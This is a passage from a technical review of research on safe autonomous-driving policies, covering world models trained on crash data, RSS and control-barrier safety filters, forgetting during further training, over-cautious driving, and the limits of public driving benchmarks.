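Sun and colleagues then train a separate network to propose good actions without copying human or expert driving. For each situation, the world model scores 50 random action sequences, and the network learns to reproduce the best-scoring one and avoid the five worst. Because the scores come from predictions, the network can learn what to avoid without crashing.

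On the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, RaWMPC reached a driving score of 88.3 and completed 70.5% of routes without a fault. The best earlier system in the comparison, HiP-AD, scored 86.8 and completed 69.1% without a fault, or about three fewer routes. The tests that removed parts of RaWMPC are more informative than this comparison.

| Version | Driving score | Routes completed without a fault (%) |
|---|---|---|
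| Full system | 88.3 | 70.5 |
| World model never tries bad actions on purpose | 83.9 | 61.7 |
| World model trained on random actions only | 70.4 | 46.8 |
| Proposal network learns only from good actions | 83.7 | 66.5 |
| Looks 5 steps ahead | 75.0 | 49.5 |
| Looks 15 steps ahead | 82.3 | 62.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with the world model | 73.6 | 51.9 |
| Proposal network drives without the check | 61.4 | 31.0 |

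Including deliberately bad actions in training improved the result by about 19 routes. Without them, the world model still trained on accidents from random driving early on, but it had fewer chances to learn which plausible-looking actions end in a crash. Predicting too far ahead also worsened results, probably because errors build up.

The last row matters most to anyone planning to use the proposal network alone. Although the network was trained on the world model's judgements, it completed fewer than half as many routes without the check as with it. Most of the safety came from the predictor, and the policy had learned only part of the predictor's ability to avoid danger.

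A predictor can also fail in conditions it wasn't trained on. Trained only in sunshine and tested only in rain, RaWMPC completed 10.8% of routes. SimLingo did slightly worse, at 9.0%. Adding rain to the training raised RaWMPC's figure only to 15.0%.

#### What the three methods have in common

In all three studies, the predictor evaluated actions better after training on unsafe driving. The gains were 3.8 points for AD-R1, 4.4 for ReSim and 4.5 for RaWMPC, but the tests are too different for the similarity to mean much.

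In AD-R1, a program draws the unsafe path into a recording, so nobody has to drive dangerously. In ReSim and RaWMPC, a simulated car carries out the unsafe actions so that the world model can learn from them. The policy can then learn from predicted crashes, but it also misses the dangers that the predictor misses. All three predictors learned mostly from the ego vehicle's own mistakes, such as driving off the road or into an obstacle. None of the studies separately measured how well the predictor predicts the danger from an aggressive driver who cuts in.

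### Safety filters with explicit rules

A safety filter checks each action while the car drives and rejects or replaces any it classifies as unsafe. A filter can use a world model, but many use explicit rules, which an engineer can inspect and sometimes prove correct.

The best-known set of rules is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident. Nobody can guarantee that the car will never be in one, since other drivers can always hit it.

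For two cars in the same lane, RSS asks what happens if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car may still be accelerating while it reacts, and then brakes less hard. To avoid a collision even then, it needs a gap of at least

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, a its greatest acceleration during that time, b the braking it can be relied on to achieve, and B the hardest braking to expect from the front car.

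Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the reaction time, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s. It then needs 21² ÷ 8 = 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car must brake at b or harder once the reaction time has passed, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will not hit the one in front, as long as the front car never reverses or brakes harder than B. The car can apply the rule to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest result, so the calculation stays simple in heavy traffic.

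#### Limits of the rule

The RSS proof assumes that the cars start with a safe gap between them, but a car that cuts in removes that gap. With the same settings, the cut-in described at the start would require a gap of 105 metres, but the other car leaves only 20. Under RSS, the other driver is responsible and the ego vehicle must brake, but RSS does not guarantee that braking will be enough. The formula for cars approaching head-on also relies on an assumption, that both cars will brake.

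The result also depends heavily on the settings. If B is infinite, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already stationary, and the safe gap in the example grows to 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such extreme caution would block traffic, and want regulators to set the values.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the formula also needs correct measurements and that road conditions vary widely. If the rear car in the example can brake at only 1 m/s² on ice, the safe gap is 206 metres. A car that always kept the distance needed on an icy hill would be safe, but few people would want to use it. The paper proposes dividing driving conditions into narrow ranges and proving the rule safe in each. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that even a correct response can make the ride uncomfortable and use more fuel.

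Researchers still build on RSS, which *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) calls a well-known approach to analysing vehicle safety. In the paper's version, a situation counts as dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so a car alongside in the next lane does not trigger braking.

#### Filters that make the smallest change

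Another common filter uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The filter allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

so h may fall more slowly the closer it gets to zero. Suppose h is the distance to a wall in metres and α is 0.5 per second. The vehicle may then approach at up to 5 m/s from 10 metres away, but only at 1 m/s from 2 metres. If the policy proposes something faster, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition.

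*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested a safety filter on a deliberately undertrained driving policy. In four 30-second simulated scenarios, the policy averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions without the filter and none with it. The filter was designed to keep the car within road boundaries, which are easier to avoid than a car that cuts in because they don't move.

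### Missed hazards and false alarms

A filter that reacts to weak signs of danger misses fewer hazards, but it also brakes unnecessarily more often. Even a very low error rate can be too high because the filter makes so many decisions. If it checks for danger ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, it will brake unnecessarily every 1,000 seconds, or about every 17 minutes. To reduce that to once in 100 hours, it could give no more than one false alarm in 3.6 million checks.

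The filter could wait for two alarms in a row before braking, which would reduce needless braking to about once in 116 days of continuous driving if errors were independent. But a shadow or reflection that causes one false alarm will probably cause another a tenth of a second later, so the benefit is much smaller. Waiting also uses up distance, though only 0.8 metres per tenth of a second in the cut-in.

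Learned predictors can raise many false alarms. RaWMPC's world model predicted 99% of the pedestrian collisions in its test, but only 52% of the pedestrian collisions it predicted were real. With the model's overall accuracy of 96%, these figures imply that about 4% of the test cases contained a pedestrian collision, and that the model raised a false alarm in about 4% of the others. A filter that checked ten times a second and braked at every alarm would brake needlessly about every two and a half seconds. On real roads, where pedestrian collisions are far rarer than in the test, nearly all its alarms would be false.

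Sun and colleagues argue that false alarms are better than missed hazards, which is reasonable for their system because it compares actions. A false alarm that adds the same penalty to all ten candidates doesn't change which one the system chooses. In a filter with a fixed threshold, it could cause safe actions to be rejected. The model was not overcautious about everything, since it missed 16% of collisions with vehicles.

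How cautious a filter should be depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking, the filter should brake whenever the chance of a crash exceeds about 0.1%, and at that threshold 999 out of 1,000 interventions would be unnecessary. Unnecessary interventions are easier to accept when the warning comes early. In the cut-in, a car that reacts at once only needs to brake gently, which is barely noticeable if the alarm is false. If it waits two seconds, it must brake almost as hard as it can, and doing that needlessly could cause a rear-end crash.

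### Learning behind a filter

A filter can also protect a policy during training, but the policy may then never learn to avoid danger on its own. If the policy steers toward an obstacle and the filter steers it away, the training algorithm records the action the policy proposed with the harmless outcome of the corrected one, so the policy isn't penalized for steering toward obstacles. This can happen whether the filter is a program or a person who blocks the action.

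In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a simple task in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Some policies trained behind a filter based on a control barrier function, and some received a safety reward that penalised unsafe proposals in proportion to how far they were from what the filter would allow. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test runs that succeeded.

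| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no safety reward | – | 51.4 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9 |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0 | 92.7 |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy that had never had one. A policy also trained with the safety reward kept most of its skill. Almost all of that came from the reward, since adding the filter in training improved the unfiltered result by less than one point. The filter added more, about four points, when the researchers randomly disturbed the robot's movements.

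*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) shows that the size of the penalty for corrections affects how well a policy performs without its safety filter. A simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight whose outer edges lay just outside the permitted area. The policy trained with a safety filter and lost points in proportion to the square of each correction. With a penalty weight of 1, it scored 214 out of 250 with the filter and 31 without it. With a weight of 10, it scored 211 in both cases, although the unfiltered results varied widely. A weight of 100 lowered the score to 202.

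These scores measure how well the drone followed its path, not how safely it flew. Without the filter, every policy broke the limits, though less often when the penalty was higher. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing the filter.

Adding a filter only after training can also lower a policy's score. A policy trained without a filter scored 222 alone and 200 with one, because it kept pushing against the limits and the filter kept stopping it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) warns of the same behaviour, but proves that training with a filter need not limit how well the policy can eventually perform. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter during and after training, so that the policy learns to choose actions the filter won't override.

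*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) provides the closest evidence for cars. Its policies had already learned to drive in simulation. They then trained further on a new map with a filter that could change their actions, and received a penalty each time it intervened. With filters that always kept a backup manoeuvre available, all 20 training runs were free of collisions once training had begun. The policy also became safer with the filter switched off. Traffic flow rose from 0.86 to 1.02 vehicles per second, so the policy did not become safer by stopping. With the filter on, the share of actions it changed fell from 13.7% to 6.1%.

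A falling intervention rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the policy would handle a hazard the filter misses. Developers can test this by switching the filter off in simulation and counting the crashes. In CBF-RL, the best policy failed in 1.0% of runs with its filter and 7.3% without it.

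## Keeping the lesson and preserving ordinary driving

A safer policy meets fewer hazards, as Liu and Feng pointed out, so it gets less practice at avoiding the ones it has already mastered. If training draws on a memory of the last 50,000 episodes, that memory holds 500 crashes when the crash rate is 1 in 100 episodes, but only five when the rate falls to 1 in 10,000.

The same weights control braking in a cut-in and speed on an open road, so as training continues, an update that improves one can weaken the other, and few crashes remain in the memory to correct the damage. Researchers call this loss of an earlier skill during later training catastrophic forgetting. A memory that never discards anything only slows this forgetting, because old crashes become an ever smaller share of its contents.

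Heavy training on hazards can also make ordinary driving worse, usually by making the car too cautious. Researchers have clearly shown in simple games that a network can forget a hazard it has learned to avoid, but the evidence from driving is limited.

### Early studies in games

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first posted in 2016) demonstrates the problem with a small game. The player earns more points higher up a hill but falls off beyond the top. The learning agent soon learned to turn back before falling, but with further training it began climbing from every position and fell again. A large penalty for falling did not prevent this, because the penalty stops having any effect once the agent's memory no longer contains any falls.

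Their remedy was a separate network F that predicts imminent catastrophe. After each fall, the program saved the last k states before it in a danger store that it never emptied, and it saved earlier states as safe. F trained on equal numbers of both. The agent then learned to predict the value

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where r is the reward, Q the expected future reward from the next state s′, and λ the size of the penalty. With this term, the agents stopped falling for good within 14 runs. Showing the ordinary agent its catastrophes more often did not help.

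The warning has to come early enough to act on. In a pole-balancing game, a k of 5 steps sometimes failed because the pole could no longer be recovered by then, so the researchers used 20. In the cut-in example from the start of the report, five steps at ten per second would cover only the last half-second, when only near-maximum braking can avoid the crash.

Lipton and colleagues also prove that the penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε, where ε is how often the best policy enters the danger zone. If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, λ is 0.5 and ε is 2%, the loss is at most 0.01. With the hill game's λ of 40, the loss could reach 0.8. A strong penalty therefore suits hazards that a good driver rarely approaches, but not a busy merge, where even a good driver is often close to danger.

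In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn Atari games for about four hours and blocked every catastrophic action. In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. A classifier then learned to imitate the person and took over the blocking. The agent mastered Pong without any catastrophes, but it kept attempting them despite a penalty for every attempt.

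The agent made 0.012 attempts per episode when it sampled from its learned probabilities, and 0.079 when it always took the most probable action. With learning switched off, the rates fell to 0.003 and zero, respectively. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave the catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. These results are good evidence that continued learning caused most of the attempts.

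New examples of hazards also take longer to collect once the policy has learned to avoid them. At first, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so the person could label 120 catastrophes in about four hours. After the agent learned to avoid them, the rate fell to about one in 100,000, and Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting 120 would have taken 110 days. It is much faster to save hazards while the policy still fails at them.

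### Evidence from driving policies

To test directly whether a driving policy retains a lesson, researchers would teach it to survive a hazard, keep training it on ordinary traffic, and then stage the hazard again. Recent studies measure related effects but do not run this exact test.

*MindDrive* (2025) trained a driving model by reinforcement learning in simulation. The model's success rate peaked at 55.1% after two passes through the training, then fell to 45.1% with more passes. The paper attributes the drop to forgetting, although overfitting to recent experience could cause a similar drop. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) studied vision-language models, which learn from images and text before they learn to drive. It reports that training on driving data erodes this earlier knowledge and can lead the planner ReCogDrive to overlook obstacles.

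Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough measurements in *ContinualDrive*. They trained two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, by imitation on seven groups of nuPlan recordings, one group after another. Both planners receive the positions of other road users directly. The table gives closed-loop scores (maximum 1) on 56 test scenes after training on all seven groups. Adapters are small added layers, trained while the original network stays frozen.

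| Update | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner | Diffusion Planner, groups in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.528 | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| All weights | 0.258 | 0.538 | 0.679 |
| Adapters only | 0.378 | 0.318 | 0.776 |
| Adapters, with replay of earlier groups | 0.454 | 0.828 | 0.786 |
| Adapters, with protected directions | 0.406 | 0.832 | 0.821 |

No update measurably improved on the original planner. On a larger set of 630 scenes, every version from the main run scored lower than the original, including the two that look slightly better in the table.

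Most of the damage to Diffusion Planner came from training on a single group, labelled "stationary". The performance of the planner with adapters collapsed when this group came last, but training on later groups largely repaired the damage when it came first. The researchers did not average the weights over time, as the original planner did, which may have made the collapse worse.

This shows that routine updates can ruin a competent planner, but it provides little evidence about hazards. The groups are types of recorded traffic, and in five of the seven, fewer than 5% of the training samples matched the group's label. Most of PlanTF's performance loss also appeared right after it trained on each group, so much of the loss came from learning the new data poorly, not from forgetting it later.

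### Storing hazards and mixing the data

The simplest protection is replay, which means storing examples of old hazards and training on them again. In the ContinualDrive test, replay used only 512 samples from each completed group, although the groups held between 11,000 and 100,000. That was enough to prevent Diffusion Planner's collapse when the damaging group came last. Training on all seven groups at once worked about as well, and the version with adapters scored 0.822. Mixing data from different groups is therefore safer than updating on each group separately, at least for this planner.

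With reinforcement learning, storing the scenario is usually better than storing the recorded run. An old run shows what happened to an earlier policy, but driving the scenario again gives the current policy new experience. If the old weakness returns, the resulting crash immediately provides a training signal. A sampler that favours likely failures, such as AlignADV's, needs a minimum weight for solved scenarios. Otherwise, it will rarely choose a scenario that the policy completes safely 99% of the time.

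The proportion of hazard scenes to ordinary driving varies widely across published work. Hazard scenes made up 13.6% of the training set in the study by Seyam and colleagues, and World Engine also mixed its generated scenes with ordinary recordings. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) raised the share of adversarial episodes from 10% at the start of training to 90% by the halfway point.

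A large share of staged hazards in the training data can lead the policy to overestimate how common danger is. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts towards the line 100 times in the recordings and cuts in on 10 of those occasions. If the developer adds 80 staged cut-ins that begin with the same drift, 90 of the 180 drifts now end in a cut-in. The policy may learn to brake at every drift, although nine in ten are harmless on the road. Adding staged drifts in which the other car stays in its lane would restore the balance without removing any of the cut-ins.

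### A penalty for departing from the base policy

A developer can also penalise the new policy π for behaving differently from the base policy π₀. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes such a term, as an option, in its general formula for reinforcement post-training. A common version maximises

J(π) − λ · E[ Σₐ π₀(a|s) log( π₀(a|s)/π(a|s) ) ],

where J is the expected reward and E averages over the states s. The sum, called the KL divergence, is zero when both policies give every action a the same probability. It grows when the new policy rarely does something that the base policy did often.

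The weight λ controls how strongly training preserves the base policy's habits, both good and bad. Suppose the base policy brakes in only 10% of cut-ins, every failure to brake ends in a crash, and each crash loses 1 point. With λ = 0.075, the best compromise is to brake in 93% of cut-ins. With λ = 1, the best compromise is only 32%, because the penalty for changing the habit further would outweigh the points saved by avoiding crashes. The same λ would have a weaker effect if each crash lost 100 points, so a developer cannot copy a weight from another study without comparing the rewards.

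*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* used a weight of 0.075 to keep its self-play policy close to one that imitates human drivers. *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025), which trains models of how road users behave, found that a smaller weight reduced collisions but risked less human-like driving.

The penalty in the self-play study is an average over the states that the policy visits during training. A hazard that no longer comes up adds nothing to that average, so the penalty does not preserve the policy's learned response to it. To preserve that response, the developer should use the policy that has already learned it as the new base and include stored scenes of the hazard in the average.

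Continuing to imitate human driving during reinforcement learning has a similar purpose. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* with R2SE, a method that trains a planner further on its hardest cases. The table gives NAVSIM scores.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.1 | 81.8 | 87.0 |
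| Reinforcement learning on hard cases, no imitation | 99.0 | 80.9 | 87.9 |
| Reinforcement learning and imitation | 98.7 | 84.3 | 89.7 |
| The same, with a switch back to the original planner | 99.0 | 86.8 | 91.6 |

Without imitation, the planner had fewer collisions but made slightly less progress than before. Restoring imitation recovered the progress but lost about a third of the gain in collision avoidance. Liu and colleagues describe the version without imitation as catastrophic forgetting, which seems too strong when progress fell by 0.9 points and the overall score rose. They also report that continual reinforcement fine-tuning lowered the overall score by 3.1 to 7.3 points, which is better evidence of forgetting.

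### Freezing parts of the network

The ContinualDrive results show that freezing most of a network's weights is not enough to preserve its old skills. Training only Diffusion Planner's adapters, which made up 0.61% of its parameters, cut its score from 0.823 to 0.318, a worse result than retraining the whole network. The original weights were intact, but the adapters altered what the network did in every scene.

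R2SE deals with this by using its adapters selectively. It freezes the original planner and trains several sets of adapters on the hardest 1% of scenes. While the car drives, a program uses the adapters' uncertainty to estimate whether the scene resembles the hard cases. If it does not, the car uses the original planner. This switch accounts for the improvement in both progress and safety in the last row of the R2SE table. The result depends on recognising hard scenes correctly, and a hazard unlike any in training could go to the wrong planner.

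Two other methods restrict changes to the network more selectively. The "protected directions" in the ContinualDrive table block most changes that would affect the network's response to earlier data. They worked about as well as replay for Diffusion Planner. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, it reduced forgetting in general but left more hard cases unsolved than the other methods did, so it protected old skills partly by preventing the network from learning new ones.

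### Ordinary driving after hazard training

Nie and colleagues tested how different kinds of hazard training affect driving in normal traffic. Their attack generator, SAGE, starts from two models of an attacking driver, one trained mainly to cause collisions and the other mainly to drive realistically. Averaging their weights in different proportions produces attackers of any strength in between, so the attacks can grow more aggressive as the policy learns.

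The policies were trained on 300 Waymo scenes in MetaDrive and tested on 70 others. The rule-based attacker in the table steers into the ego vehicle's path along a smooth curve. All figures are percentages, and speed is relative to the policy trained on unaltered logs.

| Training traffic | Route completion, normal | Collisions, normal | Speed, normal | Route completion, adversarial | Collisions, adversarial |
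|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered logs | 72 | 23 | 100 | 62 | 44 |
| CAT | 67 | 18 | 80 | 58 | 37 |
| Rule-based attacker | 63 | 13 | 66 | 50 | 33 |
| SAGE | 77 | 16 | 103 | 69 | 31 |

The policy trained against the rule-based attacker collided least in normal traffic, but it drove a third slower than the policy trained on logs and completed less of its routes. CAT's policy was cautious in the same way, but less so. SAGE's policy avoided collisions about as well as CAT's without slowing down. The difference between SAGE and CAT in normal-traffic collisions is well within the variation between training runs, but the differences in speed and completion are not.

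Nie and colleagues credit the gradual increase in the number and strength of attacks. That is plausible, but SAGE's attackers also broke far fewer traffic rules than CAT's, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Attacks that are impossible to avoid can also make a policy timid. CAT's effect on ordinary driving is also unsettled, since Mei and colleagues, an overlapping team, found that it slightly raised route completion.

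### The order of the scenarios

Most training schedules either stay the same throughout or move from easy scenes to hard ones. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lamarck's Driving School*, searched for a better order by trial. They trained policies on ten different mixtures of scenarios at a time, kept the policies that drove best, and combined and varied their mixtures for the next round. After 12 rounds they condensed the successful mixtures into a fixed schedule of six stages:

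| Training steps | Traffic |
|---|---|
| 0–25,000 | Dense traffic, with cars following closely |
| 25,000–75,000 | Smooth and well spaced |
| 75,000–150,000 | Fast, dense and changeable |
| 150,000–250,000 | Sparse, with more complex road edges |
| 250,000–275,000 | Slow, with large safety margins |
| 275,000–300,000 | Calm and steady |

On 100 Waymo test scenes, policies trained on this schedule succeeded in 85.4% and collided in 13.2%. CAT's policies succeeded in 81.6% and collided in 16.2%, and policies trained on a conventional easy-to-hard schedule succeeded in 81.0% and collided in 15.2%. On 83 nuScenes scenes, the new schedule's policies had the highest success rate (69.2%) because they left the road less often, but they collided in 21.9% of scenes, compared with 20.0% for CAT's.

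The schedule ends with 50,000 steps of easy traffic, during which a policy might forget how to handle hazards. Ye and colleagues say this last stage retains earlier abilities, but they did not test the policies on hazards before and after it. Their learning algorithm, TD3, trains on stored experience, so the policies may still have been training on earlier hazards during this stage.

They also did not run the same six stages in a different order, so the gain could come as much from the choice of scenarios, which took three million training steps of search, as from their sequence. ContinualDrive gives clearer evidence that order matters. It trained on the same groups in different orders, and the ranking of the methods changed far more than it did when only the random seed changed.

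### Signs of over-caution and forgetting

An overcautious policy may drive slowly, leave routes unfinished, wait at clear junctions, or get hit from behind more often. A simple check is to rerun a hazard scene without the attacking vehicle. If the car brakes just as hard, it has learned to brake in that kind of place rather than in response to the other vehicle.

Averages can hide forgetting. In ContinualDrive, later training made PlanTF fail 116 tests that it had passed just after learning each test's group, and pass 117 that it had failed, so the total hardly changed. Developers should therefore compare results scene by scene and examine every hazard that the old policy handled and the new one does not. Some of these changes are due to chance. Two PlanTF versions that differed only in their random seed had different results on between 4 and 13 of the 56 scenes, so developers need a second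 training run to see how much variation is normal.

Another warning sign is that results on stored hazards swing widely between checkpoints, like the swings in Pong. Testing only the final version can miss these swings.

Open-loop error is a poor indicator of worse closed-loop driving here too. It improved in 6 of PlanTF's 12 runs, while the closed-loop score fell in all 12. It did reveal Diffusion Planner's complete collapses, so it can still serve as a quick first check.

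It also helps to hold one type of scene out of every update, as Li and colleagues did with high-speed driving. With replay, Diffusion Planner kept most of its accuracy on the groups it trained on, but its average path error on the high-speed scenes rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. More than half of that rise came with the first update, before there was anything to replay.

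## Testing whether the danger is now avoided

A policy that has just practised a hazard will usually handle it better in the simulator where it practised. To find out whether the improvement goes further, a developer can run six tests, roughly in order of cost:

1. The trained scenarios again. A pass shows that the training took hold, but the policy may only have memorised the scenes. The old policy should repeat them too. Suppose it always crashes in 40 of 1,000 scenes and crashes 3% of the time in the other 960. One run through all of them finds about 69 crashes. If the same policy then repeats those 69 scenes, it crashes in only about 41, an "improvement" of 40% without any training. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) uses a retest set of this kind, the 68 nuPlan scenes in which its base planner collided.
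2. Unseen variants of the same hazard. In a cut-in, these would change the gap, the closing speed, the vehicle and the road. All variants of one recording must stay on the same side of the split between training and test, or the test will contain near-copies. A pass shows skill at this hazard, within the ranges tested.
3. Types of hazard left out of training. The scripted scenes that Seyam and colleagues used as a baseline had no cars coming from the side. After training on them, SparseDrive's score on side collisions still rose from 3.4 to 4.1 out of 5, while DiffusionDrive's improved much less. A pass is evidence of a more general ability, though the next unknown hazard may be unlike any that the developer left out.
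4. Ordinary traffic, in closed loop. A pass shows that the policy has not become noticeably timid or careless in everyday driving. It says nothing about hazards.
5. A second simulator, with a different renderer and different traffic. NegWAM, the method of Zhang and colleagues, improved on navhard, but in HUGSIM it improved only in the easy scenes. A pass makes it less likely that the policy has learned the quirks of one simulator, but two simulators can share a fault, such as drivers who never react.
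6. The road. This is the only test with real sensors, tyres and drivers. The hazard will seldom occur, so a clean drive mostly shows that nothing else has gone wrong.

### Four public benchmarks

| Benchmark | What the policy does | Other road users | Credit for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroNCAP | Drives towards a staged collision | One vehicle on a fixed path | None |
| navhard | Plans four seconds ahead, from recorded and then rendered scenes | Vehicles react by a simple rule, pedestrians do not | 5/16 of the graded part of the score |
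| Bench2Drive | Drives 220 short routes in CARLA | Simulated traffic that reacts | Share of the route completed |
| HUGSIM | Drives through 436 scenes rebuilt from recordings | Inserted cars, some of which steer at the ego vehicle | Share of the route multiplies the score |

#### NeuroNCAP

Ljungbergh and colleagues built NeuroNCAP from 14 nuScenes recordings and run each scenario 100 times, with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, heading and speed. Instead of the full 5 points, a run that ends in a collision scores

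4 × max(0, 1 − vᵢ/vᵣ),

where vᵢ is the impact speed and vᵣ the impact speed if the policy had done nothing. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points. SparseDrive reached an average of 4.64 after Seyam and colleagues trained it on attacks against itself.

In Ljungbergh and colleagues' simulated tests, the other vehicle never reacts, and the renderer cannot draw pedestrians. Simple braking can also score higher than a learned planner. A rule that brakes whenever the planner UniAD detects something less than two seconds ahead crashed in every run where the other vehicle came head-on or from the side, but its average score was 2.65, compared with 1.84 for UniAD's own planner.

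#### navhard

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, designed navhard to approximate closed-loop driving without rendering images during the test. The policy first plans four seconds from a recorded scene. It then plans again from several rendered scenes, which start at different positions near where the human driver was four seconds later. The starts closest to the end of the policy's own first plan count most. Each has the weight

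w = exp(−d²/2σ²),

where d is its distance from that endpoint and σ² is 0.1. With distances in metres, a start half a metre away counts 29% as much as one exactly at the endpoint. The two stages' scores are then multiplied, so a failure in either stage is costly.

Across 83 planners, this score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop nuPlan scores, compared with 70% for a single-stage score. Those planners received exact positions instead of camera images, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the score correlates with driving on real roads. A violation also doesn't lower the score if the human driver committed the same one. This avoids penalising a car for crossing the centre line to pass an obstacle, but a real mistake could also go unpenalised.

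In March 2026 the rule-based PDM-Closed led the leaderboard with 56.6 out of 100. The best camera-based planner, DrivoR, had 54.5. Zhang and colleagues cite 55.5 for a later camera-based planner, DriveFuture, while Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 50.6 for their own planner in *CodeWAM*. Small differences between the top scores mean little without a separate validation set. *Driving on Registers* (2026), which describes DrivoR, used a validation set that overlaps with the test set, with the organisers' consent.

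A large change in safety can also be hard to see in a total score. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) added a collision check to a planner, which raised its collision-avoidance score in the rendered scenes from 79.9 to 90.3 but its total only from 31.9 to 38.0. Declines can be hard to see as well. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) rescored planners' existing outputs with NAVSIM's newer metric and found declines in some components, such as lane keeping.

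#### Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive covers 44 kinds of situation, with five routes of roughly 150 metres for each. The planner from the LEAD study has reached a driving score of about 95, so that measure has little room left to show improvement. The share of routes completed without a fault is stricter, but with 220 routes its standard error is about three percentage points when the policy passes 70%. RaWMPC's lead of 1.4 points over the previous best system was therefore well within the range expected from chance. The benchmark's images are computer graphics, and its routes are too short to show errors that build up slowly.

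Rankings can depend on the safety measure too. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) compared four planners on 13 to 15 accident clips from Bench2Drive. UniAD ranked safer than VAD by a learned risk score but less safe by collision rate. With so few clips, neither ranking is reliable.

#### HUGSIM

In the HUGSIM benchmark, easy scenes contain no inserted cars, and extreme scenes mostly contain cars that steer at the ego vehicle. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) collects results published up to November 2026. Among these, the best planner on the standard 436 scenes was WA-JEPA, with 44.9 out of 100. The planner in *TerraTransfer++* (2026) scored 54.7, but on a different version of the benchmark and with the end of the recorded route as its goal. UniAD's score ranges from 25.7 to 34.5 depending on the version, so a developer should test the old and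 new policies on the same version.

No planner in Look's list scored above 29 in the extreme scenes. HUGSIM inserts only cars and mostly scores the planned path instead of the resulting motion. It also doesn't check the direction of travel, so it doesn't penalize driving in the oncoming lane.

### Why collision rate needs a measure of progress

Suppose policy A crashes in 20 of 1,000 runs and finishes 950, while policy B crashes in 10 of 1,000 and finishes only 400 because it often stops and waits. B crashes in half as many runs as A, but it has more crashes per 100 completed trips (2.5 compared with 2.1).

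A score that includes progress can still favour stopping. In navhard, a car that stopped safely and comfortably in both stages would lose only the progress term, which has 5 of the 16 units of weight. It could score up to (11/16)² = 47%, higher than most planners on the leaderboard. A car that starts at speed would probably score lower, but the leading planners seem to give up progress for safety. The four best learned planners in March 2026, with totals of 48 to 55, made 67–80% of the reference planner's progress in the recorded scenes. Four weaker camera-based planners, with totals of 25 to 40, made about 84%.

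*BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) tests for needless braking more directly, by pairing every hazard with a twin scene without the hazard. One set contains 356 pairs modelled on the tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. Each test starts at the last moment when braking at 6 m/s² would still avoid the collision. In the cut-in described at the start, that moment comes 1.8 seconds after the other car moves over. To pass a pair, the policy must avoid the collision and must not brake hard or swerve in the twin.

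A control policy that always braked at 6 m/s² got a perfect Euro NCAP score but passed none of the pairs. On a second set, built from 100 real dashcam incidents, it avoided 98 of the collisions but failed 93% of the twins. The best policy passed 19% of the Euro NCAP pairs and 39% of the dashcam pairs. Both tests are open-loop, so they check a single plan and don't test whether the policy would correct it a moment later. The pairing would work just as well in closed loop.

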